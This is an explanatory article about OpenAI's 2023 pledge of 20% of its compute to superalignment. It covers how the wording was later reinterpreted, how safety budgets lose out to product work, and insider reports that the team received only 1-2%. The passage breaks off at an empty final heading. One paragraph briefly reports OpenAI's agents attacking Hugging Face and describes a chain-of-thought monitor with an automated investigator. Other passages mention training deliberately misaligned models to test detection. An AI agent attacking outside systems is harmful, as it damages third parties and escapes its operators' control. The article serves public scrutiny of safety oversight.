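# OpenAI's Superalignment compute pledge and the protection of safety budgets

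## How safety teams get their resources and why they can lose them

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team, and the company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to the problem. It closed the team in May 2024. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team never received anything close to that share and that executives routinely refused its requests for more computing power (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

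### Compute, and who gets it

Compute means the specialised chips, and the time on them, that a developer needs to train, run and study AI models. Training is the long process of producing a model, in which software feeds it enormous amounts of text and adjusts its internal numbers to improve its output. Running the finished model for users, called inference, uses chips every time somebody sends a question. Researchers also need chips for trial runs and tests.

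Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimated that the final training run of OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At the rental prices Epoch assumed, $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, the run would have cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion.

A developer can't always buy more computing capacity when a team asks for it. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which covers the company's October 2026 prospectus. It can rent more at short notice, but usually at a higher unit price, and rental prices are rising. The hourly cost of an H100 chip on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon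 Valley*. OpenAI is in a similar position. Its head of hardware, Richard Ho, said in an interview for Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* that the company would need "a good long time" just to fill its own demand. Within any one quarter, then, the supply of chips is close to fixed, and a team that gets more of them mostly gets them from another team.

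Most of the compute goes to building models. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, including training, and $1.8 billion on running models for users. These figures are rough because they rely on press reports about documents OpenAI had shown to investors, and the last quarter was still a projection. Anthropic's figures come from its own filing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that compute is the company's biggest expense, at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculated that at most 27% of that went to serving paying customers. Serving customers therefore accounted for roughly a quarter of compute spending at both companies. Safety researchers usually compete most directly for chips with colleagues who are building the next model.

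Each company divides compute among its teams differently. OpenAI, as Kahn described it, reassessed compute budgets every quarter, and a team that needed more between budget meetings could make a flex request, which senior executives granted or turned down. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides it. Google has a formal allocation process, but its co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides it in favour of projects he thinks important, according to people who spoke anonymously for the Hindustan Times report. The same people said that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI laboratory DeepMind until August 2026, had voiced frustration at how little compute went to long-term research.

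Teams that don't work on safety can lose compute too. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a prominent researcher, to work on projects that included Gemini, its most powerful AI. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. A company's refusal to give a safety team chips is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the company doesn't care about safety, because it may only have ranked another project higher that quarter.

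Compute is also easier to take away than staff. To halve a team's headcount, a manager has to dismiss or move people, who will notice and object. The manager can halve the team's compute by giving the chips to another project. Everyone keeps their job, and there is no record of the experiments the team would have run.

### What alignment researchers do with chips

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably do what its developers or users intend. When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards highly rated ones. OpenAI announced the team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), arguing that this method would fail for systems much smarter than people because the raters would no longer be able to tell good work from bad. It planned to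 build an automated researcher of roughly human ability to work on alignment, and then to use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the effort.

The steps towards that goal use chips too. One is to have AI models help people judge the work of other models, which researchers call scalable oversight. For example, when one model writes a long program, a second can point out possible errors to the person rating it. Each rating then requires at least one extra model run, and training needs a great many ratings. Another step is automated search, in which software tries huge numbers of inputs to find the ones that make a model behave badly, or examines the model's internal workings for signs of such behavior. With fewer chips, the software can try fewer inputs and may miss one that causes bad behavior.

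OpenAI also planned to train misaligned models on purpose, to find out whether its methods would catch them. Each such test requires a training run, though a smaller one than a commercial model needs, and a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. The team's main paper, published in December 2023, described experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, and even this modest set-up requires a strong model.

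Some alignment research needs little compute. A theorist can work with a whiteboard, and a student can learn a good deal from a small public model. OpenAI chose compute-intensive research because it expected answers to come from experiments on powerful systems. That choice made its safety team depend on the same chips as its products.

### Why the budget is at risk

A company that funds staff who may tell it to slow down faces a problem banks have long had with their control functions, the units that check or limit the risks taken by the units that earn money. At a bank that trades bonds, for example, a separate market-risk unit calculates every evening how much the traders could lose on a bad day, and tells them to sell if that amount is over a limit. The risk unit earns no money. In a good year, the traders can point to their profits, while the risk staff can point only to losses that never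 happened and might not have happened anyway. If the head of trading also set the risk unit's budget, he would have a strong incentive to cut it.

Safety research at an AI company has the same weakness in a stronger form. Its benefit is uncertain, since an experiment may fail or the danger may turn out to be smaller than people feared. The benefit also comes late; OpenAI's team, for example, was working on systems that did not yet exist. And much of it goes to people who will never pay the company anything. OpenAI warned in its announcement that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, so research that prevented this would benefit everyone. It also said that it planned to share the results broadly and saw the safety of other developers' models as an important part of the work. That was public-spirited, and it meant that competitors would get some of the benefit of research done on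 OpenAI's chips.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses a mathematical model in which a developer divides its compute among capability research (making models more powerful), safety research and customers. Extra compute for safety must therefore come from the other two. Taking it from customers worsens their service but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays those capabilities, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but makes customers wait for better models. The better source depends on how much customers stand to gain once the developer reaches the frontier. If that gain is above a certain threshold, the compute should come from customers; below it, some should come from capability research as well.

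At the model's baseline settings, early safety research at customers' expense cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the assumed risk of development at full speed. Nobody has measured the quantities behind these results, so they illustrate a trade-off and are not forecasts. More important here, the decision in Gan's model belongs to a regulator, who wants to reduce the danger to everybody. A company's executives face the same choice, but they bear only part of the danger and collect all the revenue.

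Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, or nearly seven dollars of revenue for each dollar of serving cost. The company says demand has consistently exceeded its compute. Additional customers may bring in less than this average, but an executive who moves chips from paying users to safety experiments still gives up sales that month.

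Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested at a conference that if models keep improving fast and at a similar pace across developers, the developer with the most compute will eventually win, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. Anyone who believes this would see chips used for safety research as chips unavailable for that competition. Products also crowd out other research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* recounts a company video in which Brockman complained that demand for features such as image generation made it hard to invest in research.

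In a post about the economics of its chips and models, OpenAI wrote that growth funds continued investment in research, infrastructure and safety. This is partly true. A team whose share falls from 4% to 3% while the company's stock of chips triples ends up with more than twice as many chips. Some safety work also pays for itself, because customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't embarrass them. But executives still decide how much of the money from growth reaches the safety team, and work that no customer is asking for is the most likely to lose out.

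### Adequate, protected, checkable

Three questions about a safety budget are easily confused. The first is whether it is adequate, meaning the team has enough staff, money, tools and access to do its work. The second is whether it is protected, meaning the managers the team checks cannot cut or withhold it on their own authority. The third is whether people outside the company can verify it.

A safety budget can be adequate without being secure or easy to verify. In an invented example, a company's ten-person safety team needs about 1,800 chips around the clock for the year's experiments, and the company assigns it 2,000. The allocation sits in a spreadsheet that the head of products can edit, and the company publishes nothing about it. In March a new product attracts unexpectedly many users. The head of products moves 1,500 of the team's chips to serve them, the team drops most of its experiments,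 and nobody outside the company hears of it. The budget was unprotected even in January, when the team still had all its chips. If the company had instead assigned 100 chips that only the board could reallocate, and an outside auditor had counted them every quarter, the budget would have been secure and easy to verify but far too small for the team's experiments.

Published figures partly answer the last question. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that developers report how they allocate compute, and includes Anthropic's own numbers. Safety work took about 6% of the compute that the company used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. That is the company's own estimate for a single week,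 and the share would be smaller if the total included the chips that serve customers. It also doesn't show whether the work needed more compute, or who could have reduced the share the following week. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations monitor such measures, with access like that of its internal risk assessment teams. If they can see how Anthropic calculates the 6%, outsiders will have a way to check it.

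Chips reserved for a safety team may sit idle while another team waits, and a company that sets safety's share in advance may choose the wrong share. But among the constant-share rules tested in Gan's model, committing before anyone knows how well the safety work will turn out has only a small downside. The exception is safety work that also makes models more capable, as some alignment research does.

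### Research teams and compliance offices

Most experience with control functions comes from offices that check a company's current business. A bank's compliance office, for example, reviews current payments and customers. Its workload grows with the business, and its managers can work out how many staff it needs from the number of suspicious payments a day and the minutes each takes to review. If the office is too small, a backlog builds up that an inspector can see.

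A research team working on a future problem has no such count. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, said that it was not guaranteed to succeed, and expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially". Nobody could have said in 2023 how many chips that required. A figure like 20% signals seriousness, but no one derived it from a list of tasks. If a team with half its chips publishes fewer papers, an outsider can't tell whether the shortage or the difficulty of the problem is to blame. The banking idea of adequate resources is therefore hard to apply to alignment research. Questions about who can cut the team's budget and who can see the figures are easier to answer, because they don't require knowing how hard the problem is.

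The Superalignment team also had less power than a bank's risk unit, which can order a trader to sell. Its job was to produce knowledge, which OpenAI described as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. On the definition above, it was at best partly a control function. Its place in the budget was similar to that of a control function, because it brought in no revenue, needed the same chips as the products, and depended on executives whose plans its findings might one day delay. But an understaffed compliance office can still hold up a transaction until somebody has looked at it, and a research team that lacks chips has no similar power.

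## What OpenAI promised in 2023 and how it later described the promise

OpenAI made the pledge in a blog post of 5 July 2023, which contains two versions of it. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI announced a new team under Sutskever and Leike and said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised the same 20% "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but added that "we expect many teams to contribute".

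Someone who read only the opening would conclude that the chips were for the new team, because it mentions no other effort. The later passage commits the chips to solving a problem, so any group at OpenAI working on it could use them, including engineers scaling up someone else's method.

Leike and Sutskever wrote the post promising the compute, and they were also the people who were going to use it. They did not say how many chips they meant, which executive would provide them, or when.

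Early press coverage mostly followed the opening paragraph. Engadget's *OpenAI is forming a team to rein in superintelligent AI* reported that 20% of OpenAI's "currently secured compute power" would go to the initiative. Others soon dropped the word "secured". Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Leike for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, told his listeners that OpenAI was giving the project "over 20% of their computational resources". That was a much bigger promise than 20% of the compute already secured, because OpenAI was buying chips as fast as it could.

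### What Leike said that month

Leike discussed the pledge at length in July 2023. His remarks are the best guide to how the team understood it, because he made them before anyone had a reason to argue about it.

He also used the short form on Twitter, in a post that AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted: "20% of compute is not a small amount". He called it the largest investment in alignment ever made, and probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research until then.

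Leike was more precise in long interviews. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of Daniel Filan's AI risk research podcast AXRP, he said the compute was going "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence", which includes both versions of the pledge. Filan asked why OpenAI had chosen 20% and not 5% or 80%. Leike answered that the number had to be large enough to show that the company was serious, but that people could have doubted OpenAI would follow through on a much larger one, because it still needed a lot of compute to train leading models.

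Filan then asked whether the share would stay at about 20% as OpenAI acquired more chips. "It depends how things go", Leike said. He said "secured to date" covered everything the company had access to at the time plus everything it had ordered. He did not know how much compute the work would need. It might need much less than the pledged amount, or it might need more, in which case the team would have to ask for more.

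Wiblin got a similar definition when he read out a question from a sceptical listener. The listener said a fifth of the compute secured so far might look small in a few years, and asked whether OpenAI was raising its spending on capabilities by much more than its spending on alignment. Leike said this was the wrong comparison. He compared the pledge with earlier investment in alignment, and said the increase was "not just like a 3x, but a lot more than that". He added that nobody had forced OpenAI to promise anything.

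Leike and the listener could both be right. An amount of compute that was enormous by the standards of alignment research in 2023 could still be a small and shrinking share of OpenAI's total. If alignment takes a fixed amount of work, what matters is the absolute amount of compute, not the share. If alignment becomes harder as models become more powerful, the amount has to grow with them, and a pledge tied to OpenAI's compute in July 2023 would not grow.

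Wiblin also said that a new team with so much compute might have more chips per person than anyone else. Leike told Filan that the team had about 20 people and might have 30 by the end of the year. But he rejected Wiblin's calculation, because the compute was for the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, his group might develop a method, and another team good at running things at large scale might then use much of the compute to apply it. Leike said this in the month of the announcement, a year before the dispute broke out.

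### Four things the pledge left open

**The base.** By Leike's definition, the 20% applied to chips on order as well as chips in use. But OpenAI rents most of the computing capacity it uses from cloud companies. The main ones in 2026 were Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A rental contract gives a company a number of chips for a number of years, so "secured" could refer to the chips or to the time on them. Suppose a company rents 10,000 chips on contracts with three years left. A fifth of the chips is 2,000. A fifth of the 30,000 chip-years it has secured is 6,000 chip-years, enough to use only 1,500 chips for four years.

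OpenAI spread the pledge over four years but didn't specify an amount for any single year. There was a good research reason to start slowly. Leike told Wiblin that none of the existing methods was ready to run at scale, and he told Filan that his team still had to work out how to use the compute wisely. He hoped to solve the main research problems in roughly two years, after which most of the remaining work would be engineering. The team would need the most chips once it had an automated alignment researcher and wanted to run many copies of it.

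If the team's leaders complain in the sixth month that they have received very little, executives can answer that the chips will come in the third year, which would be consistent with the pledge. A late schedule could also delay the research, because the experiments that might produce the automated researcher need chips long before there is anything to run at scale.

OpenAI did not specify which work counted toward the pledge or which team would receive the compute. It had distinguished the new team's research from its work on current models, and Leike made the same distinction when he told Filan how the old alignment team had split. One part had worked on aligning GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. By July 2023 that work had spread to many other teams and involved more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds. The other part, which studied problems that did not exist yet, had become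 the Superalignment team.

Researchers at OpenAI could have disagreed in good faith about which side of the line a particular experiment fell on. Leike wanted to test whether his team's methods were useful by trying them on GPT-5, and AI assistance for human raters can improve a current product as well as prepare for a future system.

OpenAI didn't specify a type of chip, a unit of measurement or a level of priority for the compute it pledged. The type of chip matters because a thousand old chips do much less work than a thousand new ones. To compare chips, Epoch AI divides the number of 8-bit calculations each can theoretically perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion. A thousand chips with a third of that speed count as about 333 H100s. This measure leaves out location and priority, which also matter to researchers. Chips scattered over several data centres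 are fine for hundreds of small experiments but can't easily train one large model together, and a job may never finish if another team can reclaim its chips at any moment.

### What each reading is worth

The gap between the readings depends on how quickly OpenAI's compute grows. OpenAI's own figures, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*, put its capacity at 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and a projected 1.9 in 2025, roughly tripling each year. Newer chips also do more work for the same power, and Epoch AI estimates that, allowing for this, OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year.

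As an example based on that estimate, suppose that the chips OpenAI was running in July 2023 supply 1 unit of compute a year, and that its total compute quadruples every year. OpenAI then has 1 unit in the first year, 4 in the second, 16 in the third and 64 in the fourth, or 85 in all. Suppose also that the chips on order in July 2023 cover all the growth between the first year and the second. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of its orders, but this is a reasonable guess because Anthropic usually buys 12 to 18 months ahead.

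| Reading of the pledge | Share of compute, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units over four years | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, as it grows | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 17 | 20% |
| A fifth of the chips running or on order in July 2023 | 20% | 20% | 5% | 1.25% | 2.6 | 3.1% |
| A fifth of the chips running in July 2023 | 20% | 5% | 1.25% | 0.3% | 0.8 | 0.9% |
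| A fifth of one year's supply in 2023, spread over four years | 5% | 1.25% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.2% |

The pledge is 85 times as large under the most generous reading as under the least generous. Leike's definition corresponds to the row that includes orders, where the whole pledge amounts to about 3% of the compute OpenAI would use over the four years. Many people who heard "20% of OpenAI's compute" in 2023 took it to mean the top row.

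The shares depend more on how the pledge is read than on how fast compute grows. If total compute triples every year, as OpenAI's power capacity did, the four-year total is 40 units, and the shares in the last column become 20%, 5%, 2% and 0.5%. Nobody yet knows the growth rate for the whole period, since Epoch AI's estimate is based on 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's power figures allow a rough check without these units. A fifth of the 0.2 gigawatts it had at the end of 2023 is 40 megawatts, which would be about 2% of the capacity it projected for 2025.

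The four readings differ much less in the first year, the only one in which the Superalignment team existed. Three require OpenAI to spend 20% of its compute on the problem from the start, and the least demanding requires 5%. If the company had spread the promised compute evenly over the four years, the exact meaning of "secured to date" would have made little difference to the team before it closed in May 2024. The evidence on whether the team received anything near 20% in those ten months comes from its members' accounts.

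An uneven schedule gives a very different result. If OpenAI had given the problem a steady 1% of all its compute, the total would have reached 0.85 units by July 2027, slightly more than what a fifth of the chips it was running in July 2023 would supply in four years. But the problem would have received only 0.01 units in the first year, a twentieth of what an even schedule provides, and three-quarters of the total in the final year.

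### The senators' question and OpenAI's answer

On 21 May 2024, the day Fortune (2024) reported the team's shortage of compute, OpenAI (2024) published a safety update to coincide with an international AI summit in Seoul. OpenAI wrote that its safety work "has always happened across OpenAI" and that its investment would only increase. It listed ten safety practices, including tests before release, monitoring for abuse, child protection and election integrity, but did not mention the 20% pledge.

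Two months later, on 22 July, five U.S. senators (Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King) wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The first of their twelve questions was whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to "dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". They asked what steps it was taking if so, and what the actual percentage was if not. They cited OpenAI's announcement and the Fortune report in a footnote, but their question left out "secured to date" and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general. Answering yes would therefore have been a far larger commitment than the one in the announcement.

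Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI had promised AI safety at least 20% of the compute it "had secured", over a "multi-year period". He added that OpenAI had "always intended" the pledge to cover safety work throughout the company and not one team's research alone, and that it was still keeping the promise. This passage does not include the steps or the percentage the senators had asked for.

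Kwon kept the original base, the compute OpenAI "had secured" as of July 2023. He changed 20% to at least 20% and replaced the four-year term with a "multi-year period", which has no end date. His largest change was to the purpose, from superintelligence alignment to AI safety. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* soon dropped the July 2023 limit, reporting that OpenAI would uphold its promise to allocate 20% of "its computing resources".

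Altman dropped it too when he posted on X on 1 August that OpenAI would give "at least 20% of the computing resources" to "safety efforts" across the whole company, "as we said last july". NDTV reproduced the post. Taken literally, that would be a fifth of all OpenAI's compute.

Altman's wording made the pledged amount much larger. A fifth of all compute is 17 units in the example above, compared with 2.6 on Leike's definition. But his wording also let many more activities count towards the pledge. If "safety efforts" means everything in the May 2024 update, the compute OpenAI uses to scan for abuse or moderate content also counts, and OpenAI was already doing some of that work before the pledge. Even so, a fifth of all compute would be a lot compared with the 6% of research compute that Anthropic reported for its own safety work.

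The claim that the pledge had never been for one team drew the sharpest reaction. X users can propose corrections to posts, and other users rate them. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) preserves a correction proposed for Altman's post, which a rater marked as helpful that same day. Its writer objected that OpenAI had dedicated the compute "specifically to the superalignment effort" and not to safety across the company, and that the team had never received it.

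Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows what AI companies do about safety, made the same objection at greater length and accused OpenAI of deceiving the senators. As far as he knew, everybody, including people at OpenAI, had understood the compute to be for the Superalignment team. He also complained that most people believed OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its compute, and he thought a company that causes such a misunderstanding has a duty to clear it up. Kwon's "had secured" was accurate, but a reader who didn't already know that the pledge covered only the compute OpenAI had secured when it made the pledge would probably have missed the distinction.

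Stein-Perlman later corrected himself, accepting that OpenAI had promised the compute to superintelligence alignment and not to the Superalignment team. He quoted the passage in which the company said it expected many teams to contribute. But he thought the work of teams that refine a model after its main training, or that deal with near-term risks, did not qualify. He also maintained that OpenAI had violated the spirit of the pledge by refusing the team both the compute and a plan for when it would arrive, even if the wording allowed the company to wait until 2027.

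His corrected position fits the record of July 2023 better than OpenAI's answer does. Kwon was right that the pledge was not for one team, and Leike's interview with Wiblin is good evidence that OpenAI did not invent this afterwards. But neither the announcement nor Leike's interviews supports the wider claim that the pledge was "always" for safety efforts across the company. In July 2023 OpenAI presented the new work as an addition to its other safety work. If that other work could count toward the 20%, OpenAI might have met part of the pledge without reallocating any compute.

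OpenAI's best defence is that the two kinds of work overlap, as Leike's plan to test his methods on GPT-5 shows. That overlap would justify counting the engineers who applied the methods, but it would be a much weaker reason to count work on election integrity.

### What OpenAI has written since 2025

In February 2025, before an AI summit in Paris, OpenAI reported on its safety commitments again in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). It described its safety and alignment research teams, an internal group that advises its leaders on risk, and a board committee that can delay a model's release. It did not mention the 20% or say how much compute any of these teams had. The omission is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the report covered promises OpenAI had made at earlier summits in Bletchley and Seoul, which did not include the compute pledge.

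OpenAI may still have had the pledge on its website almost exactly two years after the Superalignment team closed. On 12 May 2026, ConductAtlas, an independent service that monitors companies' published policies, recorded a page it calls "OpenAI Safety Standards". According to ConductAtlas' *Superalignment Research Commitment*, OpenAI still wrote there that it had established a Superalignment team and was "committing 20% of our compute to solving it". If the copy is accurate, OpenAI had most likely left old text in place rather than made a new promise. The wording also omits "secured to date" and the four-year period. ConductAtlas noted that OpenAI did not define on the page how it measured compute or provide any means of verification, and concluded that the passage creates no contractual obligation to customers.

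Another 20% figure, easily confused with the pledge, appeared in August 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI expanded the software that monitors its most capable models while they work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a system that reads a model's step-by-step reasoning and passes anything suspicious to an automated investigator. OpenAI said this requires ongoing additional compute equal to "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". If the monitored models were using 30 of every 100 chips, for example, the monitoring would need about 6 more. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors, so nobody outside the company can convert the figure into a share of the total.

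This monitoring would count towards the pledge as Altman described it in his 2024 post, because it is plainly a safety effort. Under the 2023 announcement, it would count only if monitoring today's models helps to align much smarter ones. A researcher in Leike's field might well argue that it does, since automated search for bad behavior was part of Leike's plan.

The four-year period ends in July 2027. On the schedule most favourable to OpenAI, the company could have set aside no compute for superintelligence alignment before July 2026 and still provide a fifth of what its 2023 chips would supply in four years. In the worked example, that would take 1.25% of its compute in the final year.

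## What insiders say the Superalignment team received

OpenAI has never published a figure for the compute its Superalignment team used. The public accounts come from people who worked on the team or close to it. Most spoke to reporters anonymously, either in May 2024 or for an investigation published in April 2026. They agree that the team got far less compute than OpenAI had promised, but disagree about when the shortage began.

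### The first months

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman's record for The New Yorker, report that in the spring of 2023 he stopped talking about endowing a prize and began to argue for a superalignment team inside OpenAI. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes their passages about the team in *OpenAI #16*. Farrow and Marantz thought the pledged compute could be worth more than a billion dollars. Leike told them, "It was a pretty effective retention tool."

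The team combined OpenAI's earlier alignment researchers with scientists and engineers from other parts of the company, TechCrunch reported in May 2024. The team had good reason to expect a lot of chips. But the half-dozen people who spoke to Kahn said that OpenAI never set aside the promised compute, and that the team got its chips through the company's regular quarterly budget.

The quarterly allocation never came close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Kahn's sources said executives routinely refused the team's flex requests for more chips between budget meetings. A researcher with a promising idea in February, for example, would have had to wait for the next quarter's budget and compete with every other team's new ideas. The team's ten months would have included only about three such rounds.

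Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, according to the same sources. Other executives, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

A member of the team told TechCrunch that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised 20%, and that this kept the team from doing its work. If so, the company repeatedly refused requests that were well within its public pledge.

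OpenAI also never told the team how it would calculate the 20%, according to one of Kahn's sources. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the pledged compute in the fourth. Without a schedule, Leike could not show that his team had received less than it was due, so he could only argue, like the head of any other team, that it needed more chips.

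### The board crisis

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire him and gave him the news. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he later testified he had been considering such a step for at least a year. OpenAI's staff rebelled, Sutskever publicly said he deeply regretted his part, and Altman returned as chief executive. Sutskever lost his board seat. He remained formally employed until May 2024 but never came back to work.

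Some reports at the time said he was still co-leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said that after Thanksgiving he had no access to the team's work and no role in directing it. He was therefore at work for less than half of the team's existence.

In December, a few weeks after the crisis, the team published its paper on weak-to-strong generalization. In its experiments, a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people overseeing a system smarter than themselves. Kahn described the experiments as successful. They show that the team had enough compute for some serious work, although it had probably run most of them before Sutskever left. One source told Kahn that the compute shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

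Five of Kahn's sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after the crisis. They thought the team had lost its only member with enough political capital to argue successfully for chips. Another source disputed this and said the team had been short of compute from the start.

Both accounts could be partly right, since a team that was short of chips in July could have had even fewer by January. But the two would call for different remedies. If the team lost its compute because it lost Sutskever, a more influential leader might have won it back. If the shortage began in July, Sutskever could not get the compute he had announced, even as a co-founder, chief scientist and board member.

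On either account, the team's chips depended on someone winning an argument every few months. Sutskever lost his influence in a dispute over Altman's honesty, which had nothing to do with whether the team's experiments were worth running. With a protected budget, the team could have kept its chips after he lost that influence.

Leike, now the team's only active leader, had to ask Altman's executives for compute, and his relations with Altman were poor. In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman wanted to raise $5 trillion to $7 trillion for a chip venture, and many employees learned of the plan from the report. Altman insisted at an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". Leike sent him a message urging him not to falsely suggest that the effort had approval, according to the New Yorker passages that thezvi quotes.

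### The resignations and the closure

Sutskever announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI, and wrote that he was confident the company would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a person, that was "both safe and beneficial". On 17 May, Leike explained his own resignation in a series of posts on X, which *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported the same day. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

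Jan Leike wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including security, monitoring and alignment. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" over the previous few months, that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", and that the research was getting harder and harder to do.

Leike's complaint was milder than the one Kahn's sources made four days later. He described an occasional and recent struggle. In the passages that journalists quoted, he did not mention the 20% or accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise. He had reason to be careful, because OpenAI was then making departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it. But he knew the team's allocation better than almost anyone. His posts alone do not establish that the team got far less than OpenAI had pledged.

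Altman and Brockman replied on X that they were grateful to Leike and that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, which Kahn took to mean that they put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. This may help explain the refusals, since executives who expected to learn most from testing the next model would have seen less value in experiments aimed at systems that did not exist yet. In the parts of their reply that Kahn quoted, they did not deny that the team had been short of compute.

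After Leike resigned, OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. The company told Bloomberg it was integrating the group "more deeply across its research efforts", according to Engadget's *The OpenAI team tasked with protecting humanity is no more*. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over research on the risks of more powerful models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* (2024), which cites WIRED.

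OpenAI also said that this integration had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If so, the company was already breaking up the team before either leader announced his departure, and the resignations didn't cause the closure. But OpenAI might have preferred to give that account in a week when two prominent scientists had left, and outsiders can't date the decision more precisely.

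Closing the team made the pledge harder to check. While the team existed, anyone with access to the quarterly budget could compare its allocation with the 20%. After its researchers joined other groups, a person would have to sort through many teams' experiments to work out how much compute went to superintelligence alignment.

### One to two percent

The first public estimate of the team's share came almost two years later. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that it had received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Tech Brew, summarizing the investigation, wrote that the team got around 1% to 2% "on the oldest hardware", though the researcher had said this about most of the compute, not all of it.

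The researchers believed that OpenAI was reserving its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, but in the passage that thezvi quotes it disputes nothing else, including the 1% to 2% figure. The missing denial is only weak support for the figure, because a company might leave a number unchallenged because it is right, to avoid further questions, or because nobody asked about it specifically.

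In the same passage, Leike complains to Murati about the shortage, and she tells him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Farrow and Marantz paraphrase the exchange and do not identify who described it to them. If their account is accurate, it supports the source who told Kahn that the shortage went back to the beginning. It also counts against the most charitable explanation of the low share, that OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute later, because an executive with such a plan would have told Leike to wait.

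The age of the chips matters because the four people gave a percentage without explaining how they measured it. If they counted chips, and the team's 2% ran at a third of the speed of the rest, the team had about 0.7% of the company's computing power. If they had already allowed for speed, the 1% to 2% figure needs no adjustment.

Even so, 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute is a substantial amount. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, so that share would be worth $68 million to $136 million a year, or roughly $3 million to $5 million for each of the team's 25 or so researchers. It would be worth less if the team got old chips. Leike had said in 2023 that the right comparison was with what the world had previously invested in alignment, and by that measure the team may still have had a lot of compute. But it had much less than OpenAI had announced, and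 perhaps too little for experiments on the most capable models.

### The reported share and the pledge

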